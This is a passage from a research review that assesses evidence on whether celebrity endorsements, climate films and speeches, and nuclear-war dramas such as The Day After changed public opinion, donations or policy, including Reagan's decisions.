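Nie and colleagues think it more likely that plastic took up attention that other problems would have received than that the cause was moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel excused from another. If moral licensing were the cause, support should have fallen most in the celebrity group, the only one that had cut its plastic use, and it did not. Other studies have found that helping with one problem can either encourage or discourage action on another. Nie and colleagues cite a campaign to save water that also reduced electricity use, and an experiment in which hearing about a cheap nudge toward green energy lowered support for a carbon tax. A campaign for one cause can therefore reduce support for a related cause, but there is too little evidence here to say how often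 this happens.

Organisations that endorse a policy may add as little as the celebrity did. Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026), in *Can interest groups shape public opinion?*, showed 9,000 people in Germany and Britain messages in favour of either subsidies for electric vehicles or a carbon tax. Some messages came from Greenpeace or a coalition of groups, and others had no named sender. The messages raised support for the subsidies but not for the tax. Naming the sender made no difference, and broad coalitions did no better than a single group. The messages that worked seemed to do so mainly because people inferred that the policy was popular, and there was almost no sign that the messages made the issue more salient.

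### When the messenger doesn't follow the advice

Famous people who ask others to cut emissions often have large houses and take a lot of flights. In the first study in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) found that people were more likely to support policies to cut emissions when the researcher advocating them had a low carbon footprint. A large footprint badly damaged the researcher's credibility and weakened the audience's intention to save energy, as in their earlier work.

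The carbon footprint of a person who recommends a carbon tax has no bearing on whether the tax would work. But it may show listeners how seriously the speaker takes the problem, and people who can't check the science themselves have to rely on such clues.

In a second study, Attari and colleagues found that communicators lost much less credibility if they had since cut their own emissions, so advocates don't need a history of low emissions. This finding concerns credibility, though, and support for the policy might not recover to the same extent. The communicators were also researchers. A film star such as Leonardo DiCaprio might lose less credibility, because audiences expect film stars to live extravagantly, or more, because his travel makes the news.

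### Conditions for an effective endorsement

The table groups the experiments by what the endorser had to beat.

| Experiment | Sample | Endorser | Alternative | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Students in Vietnam, about 330 per group | Model, with workshop | Unrelated workshop | Straws and spoons used | 29% fewer |
| Alatas and colleagues | Twitter users in Indonesia | Celebrities | Ordinary user's name | Likes and retweets | 72% more |
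| Nie and colleagues | The same Vietnamese students | Model, with workshop | Workshop alone | Support for plastics policies | None found |
| Hartmann and colleagues | 9,000 people in Germany and Britain | Interest groups | No named sender | Support for climate policies | None found |
| *Are Goodwill Ambassadors Good for Business?* | 1,121 US residents | Shakira | UNICEF official | Gift out of $100 | $1.15 less, not significant |
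| He and Lee | 550 people | Yao Ming | Police officer | Attitude to ivory ban | Slightly worse |

Celebrities did best when the alternative was an unknown person or no endorser, and when the outcome was a small act that people could perform at once. This is the best established of the conditions because two large field experiments on unrelated subjects support it. It is harder to tell whether the alternative or the type of outcome matters, because neither field experiment included an expert, and the two experiments that compared a celebrity with an expert mainly measured attitudes or intentions. Separating these explanations would require one experiment that compares a celebrity, an expert and no endorser and records what people actually do.

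A celebrity's fit with the cause probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity among marketers suggests. In one experiment, the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, was a more effective endorser of a fictional Parkinson's charity than Harrison Ford was. In the ivory trial, viewers who found the presenter credible were more inclined to act, and those who found the presenter attractive were more inclined to talk about the announcement. These are correlations, and people who already oppose the ivory trade may find anyone who condemns it credible. Hoang Thuy suited the plastics campaign very well, but the researchers did not test an unsuitable celebrity, so we can't tell how much fit contributed to her success.

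Celebrities' messages were clearly shared more when they spoke in their own voice, at least on Twitter in Indonesia in 2015 and 2016, but nobody has shown that this increases donations. The studies by Attari and colleagues consistently support the view that advocates should follow their own advice, but they come from one team and cover one subject. Hardly any celebrity's personal conduct affects the risk of nuclear war, and it isn't obvious what would count as hypocrisy there, except perhaps owning shares in a weapons company.

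Endorsement has its weakest record in increasing support for laws. The workshop in Vietnam and the messages about subsidies both changed opinions, but adding an endorser's name to the argument had no detectable further effect. Those experiments tested one celebrity and a few organisations on environmental policies that most people had already heard of. A famous endorser might have more effect when the danger is unfamiliar, because people have no opinion yet and many would otherwise never hear the argument.

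## Have films and famous advocates changed opinion, giving or policy on climate?

Climate campaigners have used a documentary, an Oscar speech and school strikes to win support. Hollywood disaster films and a papal letter have carried similar warnings. Researchers have tracked what people bought, said or voted for after several of these. The most careful study is of *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary in which former US vice president Al Gore presents the evidence for climate change and calls on viewers to act.

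### Carbon offsets near the cinemas

A carbon offset is a payment toward a project that cuts emissions, such as a wind farm or a new forest, to make up for the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, tested whether the film led people to buy offsets. The distributor gave him a list of the 1,389 zip codes (US postcode areas) where cinemas showed the film. Carbonfund, a non-profit that sells offsets, gave him records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008.

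Jacobsen counted a zip code as close if its centre was within 10 miles of the centre of one where the film was showing. The film earned 82 percent of its US box office in June and July 2006, so he looked for a rise in purchases during those two months. Close areas have more people and always bought more offsets, typically about 7.4 times as many in total as distant areas. He therefore estimated how much this gap widened while the film was in cinemas:

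ln(offsets per person) = α + γ₁ × Close + γ₂ × Close × Summer + ω

Close is 1 for areas near a screening and 0 for the rest, and Summer is 1 in June and July 2006. The coefficient γ₁ is the usual gap between the two groups, and γ₂ is the effect attributed to the film. The term ω varies by month and accounts for anything that changed purchases everywhere, such as Christmas gifts. The estimate implies that purchases in close areas rose by *e*^γ₂ − 1, or 49.5 percent, relative to distant ones. Two other statistical models gave increases of 45 and 63 percent.

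Hardly anyone was buying offsets, so the absolute numbers are small. Carbonfund sold 544 in close areas during the two months. If that was 49.5 percent more than it would otherwise have sold, the film produced

544 − 544 / 1.495 ≈ 180 extra purchases.

Jacobsen's own figure is 182 extra purchases, worth $16,150, or one for about every 17 close zip codes in his data. Carbonfund had at most 2.5 percent of the retail market. If other sellers gained in the same proportion, Americans bought about 7,280 extra offsets for $646,000, or about 3 cents for every dollar they spent on tickets. The offsets would cover a year's emissions from roughly 5,500 average American households, out of more than 100 million. These national figures extrapolate from a single seller, so they could be far off.

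People near cinemas might have bought more offsets that summer anyway, so Jacobsen compared trends in the two groups. They were similar before the release and after the film left cinemas. The estimated effect was larger within five miles of a screening than between five and ten miles away, although differences between distance bands were mostly not significant. It stayed at around 40 percent when he allowed for demographic differences and for a steady divergence between the groups over time. The check on earlier trends is fairly weak because the records begin only three months before the film opened. Still, any other explanation has to account for a jump in purchases that began with the film's release and faded as it left cinemas.

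Carbonfund's offsets typically covered one year, so if the effect had lasted, purchases should have risen again in June and July 2007 as buyers renewed, but they did not. Jacobsen compared areas rather than following individual buyers, so a few may have renewed without producing a visible increase. Carbonfund also sent no reminder when an offset expired, and an email might have kept more customers. Purchases did not dip in the months after the film, which suggests that it led to additional purchases and did not just bring forward planned ones.

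The method misses the effect of any nationwide publicity, which would have raised purchases in both groups. The film's total effect on offsets may therefore have been larger than 50 percent.

### Opinion after the film

Jacobsen cites a Pew Research Center finding that the share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the Earth rose from 41 percent in June 2006 to 50 percent in July. The film's viewers can't account for most of this increase. The film earned about $20 million in those two months, which at roughly $6.50 a ticket means 3 million admissions, or 1 percent of the population. Even if every viewer had changed their mind, the national figure would have risen by only one point. The rest must have come from news coverage of the film, conversations about it, or something else, including sampling error.

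Other polls show a smaller change. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reported that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 36 percent in March 2006 to 41 percent a year later. But it had already risen by 10 points in the two years before that, a period that included Hurricane Katrina. The share who blamed human activity for rising temperatures was 61 percent in both 2003 and 2007. The film therefore seems to have had little lasting effect on whether the public as a whole believed its main scientific message, though it may have increased concern.

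The film's immediate effects on people who saw it were clearer. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied one sample of moviegoers and another of students. Watching the film increased knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce greenhouse gases. Among the students, however, willingness to act straight after the film did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

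The British film *The Age of Stupid* had a similarly brief effect. Howell surveyed viewers at three points and found that the film increased their concern about climate change, motivation to act and sense that they could make a difference. These effects had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later, although the film did prompt some changes in behaviour. The audience was already unusually worried about the climate and often in contact with campaign groups, so the film had less room to change their minds.

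A film could still have lasting effects that surveys of ordinary viewers would miss, by changing the lives of a few people. In *Ten years on* (2016), John Cook writes that he had given climate change little thought until he saw Gore's film. It led to conversations with relatives who rejected the science, then to founding the website Skeptical Science, and eventually to a career in climate communication research. He says he knows of many other communicators with similar stories. Such recollections are weak evidence, and nobody knows how many of these people would have found the subject anyway. But they suggest how a short burst of attention could have lasting effects, much as Downs thought new agencies could outlive the alarm that created them.

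### Disaster films and television drama

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood film about a sudden new ice age, reached a much larger audience than Gore's documentary. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the film's release and again four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen it. Leiserowitz's later essay *The Day After Tomorrow* reports that 83 percent of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of non-viewers. Viewers also expressed more support for climate policy and more willingness to change their behaviour, and the film seemed to affect how they intended to vote.

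These differences remained after Leiserowitz controlled for demographics and politics. Yet people choose which films to watch, and someone already interested in climate change may be more likely to buy a ticket than someone of the same age, education and party who isn't. The 11-point gap is therefore probably an upper estimate of the film's effect on concern. About 10 percent of Americans saw it, so even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised national concern by only

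0.10 × 11 ≈ 1 percentage point.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe and colleagues also found more concern among British filmgoers, at least in the short term. American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think that global warming could cause a new ice age, so they seem to have believed part of the plot as well as the general warning.

The film also led people to look for information about global warming. Hart and Leiserowitz found that traffic to six websites on the subject was higher than usual from 10 days before the release until 19 days after. Publicity for the film caused the rise before the release. Three of the websites launched on or near the release date, and at least two of them missed the first week of extra interest.

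Randomised trials avoid the problem of people choosing what they watch. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a 1,014-person trial of a climate change episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary*. Watching it strengthened several beliefs and attitudes favourable to climate action. The effects shrank but were often still present 7 to 10 days later. This is good evidence that fiction can change views, but the follow-up was short compared with Howell's, which found no remaining effect after about three months.

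Fiction can raise money too. Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado (2024), in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, randomly assigned 1,085 British adults to conditions that included a climate story as text, audio or video, and measured actual donations as well as intentions. They found that the videos could increase giving, but the online study gave participants a chance to donate, whereas a cinema audience has to find a charity afterwards.

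The evidence on *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire starring Leonardo DiCaprio, is more confusing. The film is an allegory about climate change in which astronomers try to warn the world about a comet, but politicians and television hosts dismiss them. Merry and Payne surveyed a representative sample of 2,045 people a few months after the release for *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*. Viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, among both Democrats and Republicans.

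A survey by the campaign group Potential Energy, with over 2,700 responses, found a partisan split. According to Marshall and Lu's *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, watching the film made Democrats 1 percent and independents 9 percent more supportive of immediate government action, but made Republicans 15 percent less supportive.

Both results could be accurate. Republicans who became absorbed in the film may have already been sympathetic, while the average Republican viewer found it irritating. Merry and Payne's study is the better of the two because its sample and analysis are public, whereas Marshall and Lu say little about how they reached their estimates. But Merry and Payne report a correlation from a single survey, which can't show that absorption changed anyone's attitude. Nobody has yet established whether the film did more good than harm for its cause.

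### DiCaprio, Thunberg and Pope Francis

Some celebrities have reached enormous audiences by speaking about climate change outside films. Goodman, Doyle and Farrell note that DiCaprio, Alec Baldwin and Arnold Schwarzenegger all spoke at the 2015 climate negotiations in Paris. The three researchers think celebrities can help bring the subject into everyday culture, but worry that the spectacle distracts from the issue and encourages people to respond mainly as consumers.

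DiCaprio gave his best-known speech a few months later, in February 2016, when he accepted an Oscar and called for action on climate change. Eric Leas and colleagues measured the response in a paper published that year. Tweets mentioning climate change or global warming rose by 636 percent, to more than 250,000 on the day. Google searches for "climate change" rose by 261 percent and stayed higher than usual for four more days. Traditional news coverage did not increase significantly.

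The timing strongly suggests that the speech caused the increase in searches. Searches also rose for phrases related to what DiCaprio had said, such as "hottest year", but not for related subjects he had left out, such as electric cars. Searches increased more than on an average day of the Paris conference, where governments adopted a treaty, which suggests that search volume is a poor guide to political importance. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

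The evidence on Greta Thunberg, the Swedish teenager whose school strike began in 2018, concerns what people intended to do. Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 1,300 Americans and found that those more familiar with her were more willing to take collective action on climate, such as contacting officials or giving money, and more confident that people acting together could make a difference. The pattern held across age groups and the political spectrum, though it may have been stronger among liberals.

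Sabherwal and colleagues controlled for respondents' general support for climate activism, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but people who are already thinking of joining a protest may still pay more attention to news about protesters. Respondents were surveyed at a single point in time, so the data can't show which came first.

Studies of Pope Francis have produced more clearly conflicting results. In June 2015 he published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that called climate change a moral problem. Nan Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans before and after its publication. On average, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than people who had not. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other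 conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also tended to consider the pope less credible on the subject.

In a more encouraging study, Edward Maibach and colleagues (2015) surveyed Americans in the spring and again in the autumn, after the pope had visited the United States, and found that concern about climate change had increased, particularly among Catholics. About 17 percent of Americans and 35 percent of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views. In a randomised experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017), people who saw a photograph of the pope beforehand were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue.

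These findings conflict less than they appear to. The experiment shows that a reminder of the pope can change how people think about climate change for at least a few minutes. The rise in concern between spring and autumn could partly reflect other events that year, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. The partisan pattern that Li and colleagues found could also arise because people who follow politics closely are more likely both to have heard of an encyclical and to hold their party's view on climate. The pope probably made the moral side of the issue more prominent, but there is no clear evidence that he won over conservatives.

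Scientists who campaign don't seem to influence policy views much either. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* describes a large experiment in which participants read about protests against oil and gas drilling. Some versions described a scientist endorsing or joining the protest, while others did not mention scientists. The experiment found little evidence that a scientist's involvement increased support for climate policies or donations to environmental causes.

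### Did Gore polarise the issue?

Some people sympathetic to climate action think Gore did more harm than good by making global warming look like a Democratic cause. Common Dreams' *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009) observed that confidence in climate science appeared to fall in the years after his film, when media coverage was at its height. Gore shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign, but many Republicans had reason to distrust him because he was the Democrat who had lost the disputed 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush.

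The most systematic test is by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012). They combined 74 opinion surveys into a quarterly index of how threatening Americans considered climate change between 2002 and 2010. They then compared possible causes of the index's rises and falls, including extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, the economy and signals from political leaders. The state of the economy and cues from the two parties' leaders had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but the coverage itself depended heavily on what politicians were doing. Scientific information had very little effect, and weather extremes had no detectable effect.

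Cook reports that a study linked media mentions of Gore's film to greater concern about climate change. He also reports that polarisation decreased after the film's release, and quotes Brulle as saying that the study should "close down forever" the idea that Gore caused the partisan divide.

Brulle's conclusion is stronger than the study can support. A national index measures concern among Americans as a whole, so it is not well suited to detecting whether Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Gore. Gore's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of party leaders' signals, since he had been a party leader himself.

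But other evidence mostly supports Brulle. Gallup found that concern rose among supporters of both parties between 2004 and 2007, the opposite of what the charge against Gore predicts. Jacobsen found no sign that the film had less effect on offset purchases in conservative areas. Concern had also split along party lines well before the film. It fell from 40 to 33 percent between 2000 and 2001, after Bush became president, largely because Republicans became less worried. Gallup suggests they may have been following his scepticism.

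The division goes back further. In the autumn of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for action on global warming ahead of the international negotiations at Kyoto, and political psychologists surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Their article in *Resources*, *American Opinion on Global Warming*, reports that opinion looked stable overall but changed dramatically within particular groups. Strong Democrats moved toward the president's position. Gore was vice president at the time, so he may have contributed to the partisan divide in the 1990s even if his film did little to widen it.

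A severe recession is a more plausible cause of the later fall in belief than the film is. Smith and Leiserowitz cite surveys in which the share of Americans who believed global warming was happening fell by 14 percentage points between 2008 and 2010. The fall came more than two years after the film's release and after the recession had begun. The economic effect that Brulle and colleagues estimated supports this explanation, as does Wlezien's point that a new problem can displace an old one.

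### School strikes and votes

Few studies connect this publicity with political decisions. One exception is *The Power of Youth* (2022), a study by Marc Fabel and colleagues of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that grew out of Thunberg's protest. They examined nearly 4,000 climate protests in Germany during 2019 and used mobile phone location data to estimate how many people from each county took part.

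The Green Party's vote share increased more in counties with higher protest participation. Most protesters were too young to vote, so they must have influenced others, and the researchers found evidence that parents had adopted their children's views. Local newspapers also covered climate change more, and Green politicians posted about it more often.

Counties with many young protesters may have been shifting toward green politics anyway. Fabel and colleagues used several methods to account for this, and their results held up, but none of these methods is as convincing as random assignment. The study also measured votes rather than laws. The German government presented a package of climate measures on 20 September 2019, the day of one of the largest strikes, but the study can't show whether the strikes produced or strengthened that package. Finding out would require records of the government's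 negotiations.

The strikes were also local and repeated, unlike films and speeches. A parent of a striking pupil would have heard the argument many times from someone they knew. This may explain why the strikes influenced votes while films had only brief effects, but no study has compared the two directly.

### Which messages work now?

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), by Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, compared messages that campaigners could use. The researchers invited experts to submit online exercises and tested 17 of them, each about five minutes long, on 31,324 US residents. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Everyone could then take various actions on climate, including sending a real letter to their political representative and donating money that the researchers supplied.

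| Type of action | Examples | Most effective message | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Joining a newsletter, promising to attend a march | Collective action succeeds and feels good | 10 points |
| Political | Signing a petition, writing to a representative | Collective action succeeds and feels good | 6 points |
| Financial | Donating, promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels | America's natural places are pure and sacred | 6 points |
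| Personal | Promising to eat less beef and fly less | Climate change will cost your household more than you think | 6 points |

The message about collective action credited the Sunrise Movement, a group of young American climate activists, with helping to advance a major climate law. It also told people that taking part would make them happier. Follow-up studies suggested that both parts of the message contributed to its effect. A message that combined hope of success with frightening predictions was less effective. This might be relevant to disaster films, although five minutes of text is very different from a film.

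The top message in each row was not significantly better than the runner-up, so the rankings are less secure than the finding that several messages worked. Many outcomes were only promises, so the results for real actions deserve more weight. In the control group, 65 percent committed to attending a climate march, which is hard to believe when only 22 percent signed up for a newsletter. A patriotic message about preserving the American way of life worked best for letters, raising the odds of writing one by 27 percent. Since 41 percent of the control group wrote a letter, this implies an increase to about 47 percent. The message about purity worked best for donations, raising the average by 7 percent of the maximum gift.

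That message also increased financial action among Republicans by 7 points, whereas most of the others had little effect on them. None of the 17 featured a celebrity or a film. The closest to an endorsement described experts and politicians from both parties supporting climate action, and it was not the most effective for any type of action.

Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues could not detect any remaining effect, but they may have missed one because only a quarter of participants answered the second survey. By then, participants who wrote to their representative had already sent the letter, and the charities had received their donations.

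## Did films and novels about weapons of mass destruction change opinion or policy?

The television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983. At least a third of Americans watched it that evening, compared with about a tenth who saw the unrelated film *The Day After Tomorrow*. The drama follows ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis in Germany turns into a Soviet missile attack. By the end, almost all the main characters are dead or dying.

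Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the film's audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film. Another estimate is just over 80 million. The film was watched in 46 percent of all homes with a television and 62 percent of homes where a set was switched on. Either estimate makes the broadcast an unusually large test of whether one film can change a country's views on a catastrophic risk.

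### What each side expected

Opponents and supporters of President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up both expected the film to change minds. Activists who wanted a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Overpeck quotes one who said ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The director, Nicholas Meyer, spoke of clobbering 60 million people over the head. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "an ignorant public hysteria".

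White House staff also took *The Day After* seriously. In a memo on 3 November, an official named Kevin Hopkins warned Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's senior advisers, that the film could have "a significant effect on public opinion". Hopkins (1983) recommended that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the broadcast. He also drafted a newspaper article advising conservatives not to attack ABC, quibble about the dialogue and plot or dispute how bad a nuclear war would be. Instead, he suggested they agree that it would be horrible and argue that Reagan's policies were the way to prevent it.

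Reagan does not seem to have given the speech, but his administration followed much the same approach. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and said it showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, which was already the basis of American policy. Staff answering the White House telephones had a form, *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983), whose first question was whether Reagan was "on the right track in trying to reduce the number of Nuclear Weapons".

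### Two surveys with different answers

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not shift in any important way. The one surprise was a gain for Reagan, which the researchers describe as a rally-round-the-flag effect, the tendency to support a president when the country seems to be in danger. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass campaign.

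Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, came to a very different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards, and found substantial effects on the salience of nuclear war and on how people felt about it. Respondents thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one, but were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

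The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Crossen and colleagues asked mainly about opinions on weapons and policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked about salience, emotions and people's sense of their own influence. Someone can think about nuclear war much more often without changing their view of the MX missile.

Timing matters too. The two designs measured different combinations of causes:

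change during the evening = film + Shultz

change since early November = film + Shultz + two weeks of publicity + other news

Before the broadcast, *Newsweek* put the film on its cover and a teachers' association urged parents not to let children watch it alone. Crossen and colleagues made their first calls after this publicity had already had its effect on opinions, so they could not detect that effect. Schofield and Pavelchak could detect some of it, and many of the changes they found occurred in the whole sample rather than only among viewers. They suggest that the controversy contributed to the film's impact.

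Other news could also have produced the same pattern. On 22 November the West German parliament voted to go ahead with new American missiles, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. These events could have frightened people whether or not they had watched ABC. Questioning the same people twice could also have affected the results, because an interview about nuclear war may itself lead someone to pay attention to the subject. Viewers' greater intention to act is harder to explain by outside events, though people who were already concerned may have been more likely to watch.

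The evening survey avoids most of these problems, but it gave people very little time to think. It also can't separate the effect of the film from the effect of what followed it. People who answered the telephone late enough could already have watched Shultz defend the administration, which may explain some of Reagan's gain.

### What national polls add

Polls over a longer period, collected in Powell's (2023) University of Chicago master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, suggest that the film raised the prominence of nuclear war more than the fear of it. In one series with identical wording, the share of people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51 percent in June 1983, 59 percent in late September and 60 percent in early December. Nearly all of the increase came between the June and September polls, before the broadcast. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner during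 that period, on 1 September.

The share of poll respondents who thought a nuclear war likely or inevitable averaged about 39 percent in 1983, slightly less than in 1982. These averages are rough because Powell combined questions about the next few years with questions about any time in the future. Pollsters' interest is easier to see, since four of the seven questions he found for 1983 were asked in November or later.

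In a poll on 8 December, 18 percent of respondents named nuclear war or a related subject as the country's top concern, compared with an average of 9 percent over the year. This fits Schofield and Pavelchak's finding on salience, although the Soviet walkout could also have caused the increase. Many more respondents, 52 percent, named economic problems. Nuclear war came closest to matching the economy in 1985, when economic worries were relatively low, as Wlezien's account of competing problems would predict.

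Opinion on policy may have moved so little partly because activists had already persuaded much of the public. Overpeck cites polls from 1982 in which as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. David Craig, whose book argues that the film helped end the Cold War, gave the same reason when he told the Boston broadcaster GBH that the film caused only a "nominal shift in public opinion".

Prior agreement can't be the whole explanation, because a television series with nearly the opposite politics had no more effect on opinion. In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, about life in the United States under Soviet occupation. William Adams, one of the researchers on the 1983 telephone study, polled before and after it and again found almost no change, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), a conservative research institute.

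### From alarm to action

Schofield and Pavelchak measured intentions, and there is little evidence that many people acted on them. Overpeck reports that the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, but the film had shown that town being destroyed, and many residents had appeared in it as extras.

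The fall in people's sense of their own influence may help explain this. Powell cites a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics and more inclined to take part in it, while those who thought annihilation likely and doubted that humanity would come through were less so. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a frightening film could increase either or both. *The Day After* didn't offer viewers any particular action to take, and activists couldn't suggest one during the broadcast because ABC refused to run their advertisement then.

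Overpeck finds that people interpreted the film according to their existing politics, although both camps had treated viewers as easily led. A television news programme followed two families, one for disarmament and one for deterrence. Both families agreed that the film argued against deterrence, and each came away surer of its own position.

### Did the film change Reagan?

Even if the film did not change public opinion on weapons, it could have influenced policy by influencing Reagan. Craig told GBH that, according to historians, it led to "a whole reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric, tone and policy. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* calls the film a turning point for foreign policy. Reagan's diary allows an unusually good test of whether the film influenced him directly.

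Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October records that he watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David that morning, almost six weeks before its broadcast. He found it powerful and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to ensure that there was never a nuclear war, a conclusion most antinuclear activists would have rejected. On 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue its existing policies.

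Reagan's immediate decisions were consistent with the diary. He still insisted on placing Pershing II missiles in Europe, believing that they would push the Soviets back into negotiations, and the first ones went to West Germany that month. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. In Overpeck's reading of the memoirs, Reagan concluded from this period that he should speed up research on missile defence.

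Reagan also held many of his later views before he saw the film. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped their equivalents. In April 1982 he said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The speech that Hopkins drafted lists arms reductions, the European offer and missile defence as existing policies. The 1987 treaty to eliminate American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles largely put the 1981 offer into effect. The film can't have given Reagan that idea, though it could have made him more eager to pursue it.

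Reagan's tone did change around this time. In January 1984 he gave a speech that dwelt on the common interest of the United States and the Soviet Union in avoiding war. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that *The Day After* was one of three experiences in autumn 1983 that made him more afraid of an accidental war. The other two were a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in early November that simulated the use of nuclear weapons. *The Nation* cites Soviet documents showing that senior officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use such exercises as cover for a real attack.

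The diary supports parts of this account. Reagan described the war plan briefing on 18 November as "a most sobering experience". In the same entry he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He also wrote that he and Shultz had discussed new channels to Moscow. But he did not mention Able Archer in that entry or connect the Soviets' fear with the film. The film did not lead to the briefing either, since he had requested it in October 1981. Seven years later, he wrote in his memoirs that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film.

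Two popular anecdotes add very little evidence. Meyer said that Edmund Morris, Reagan's official biographer, told him he had never seen Reagan upset except after the film. Morris did not become the official biographer until 1985, so he is unlikely to have seen Reagan's reaction. Meyer is also supposed to have received a telegram saying "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." According to The Nation, the administration sent it after the 1986 Reykjavik summit, but Powell says Reagan himself sent it during the treaty negotiations. Meyer has reportedly called the telegram a myth.

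| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The film upset Reagan | His diary on the day he watched it | Documented |
| His staff tried to use it to defend existing policy | Hopkins's memo, the diary, the telephone form | Documented |
| It made the war plan briefing more vivid | His memoirs, published in 1990 | Recollected later |
| It convinced him that nobody could win a nuclear war | He had already said so in 1982 | Contradicted by the dates |
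| It softened his approach to the Soviets | The timing of his speeches | Inferred, with other causes likely |
| It helped bring about the 1987 treaty | The doubtful telegram | Inferred, with very little support |

Any link between the film and the treaty also has to account for Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan made little progress with the Soviets until Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and the treaty followed more than two years later. In The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, one contributor considers it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, but counts it as one factor among many. That seems about right, since the film probably strengthened Reagan's existing fear of nuclear war, but nobody has found a decision that he would clearly have made differently without it.

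### *WarGames* and *The Cobra Event*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, five months before *The Day After*. At a White House meeting a few days later, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. About a week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role.

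This chain of events is more convincing than the one from *The Day After* to the treaty, because each step led to the next within the government. But the film probably sped up work that specialists had already begun. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation whom the film's writers consulted, had warned about the vulnerability of shared computers in 1967, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. In Kingdon's terms, specialists already had a solution, and Reagan's question turned their concern into a problem that the president recognised. Part of the result was also short-lived, because in 1987 Congress moved responsibility for the security of most civilian government computers from the NSA to another agency.

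The influence of *The Cobra Event* is harder to assess. In Richard Preston's 1997 novel, a terrorist attacks New York with a genetically engineered virus. According to press reports from 1998, the book alarmed President Bill Clinton, who asked officials how realistic it was. That April he discussed biological weapons with a group of outside scientists and other experts, and in June he asked Congress for nearly $300 million for defences, including a stockpile of medicines.

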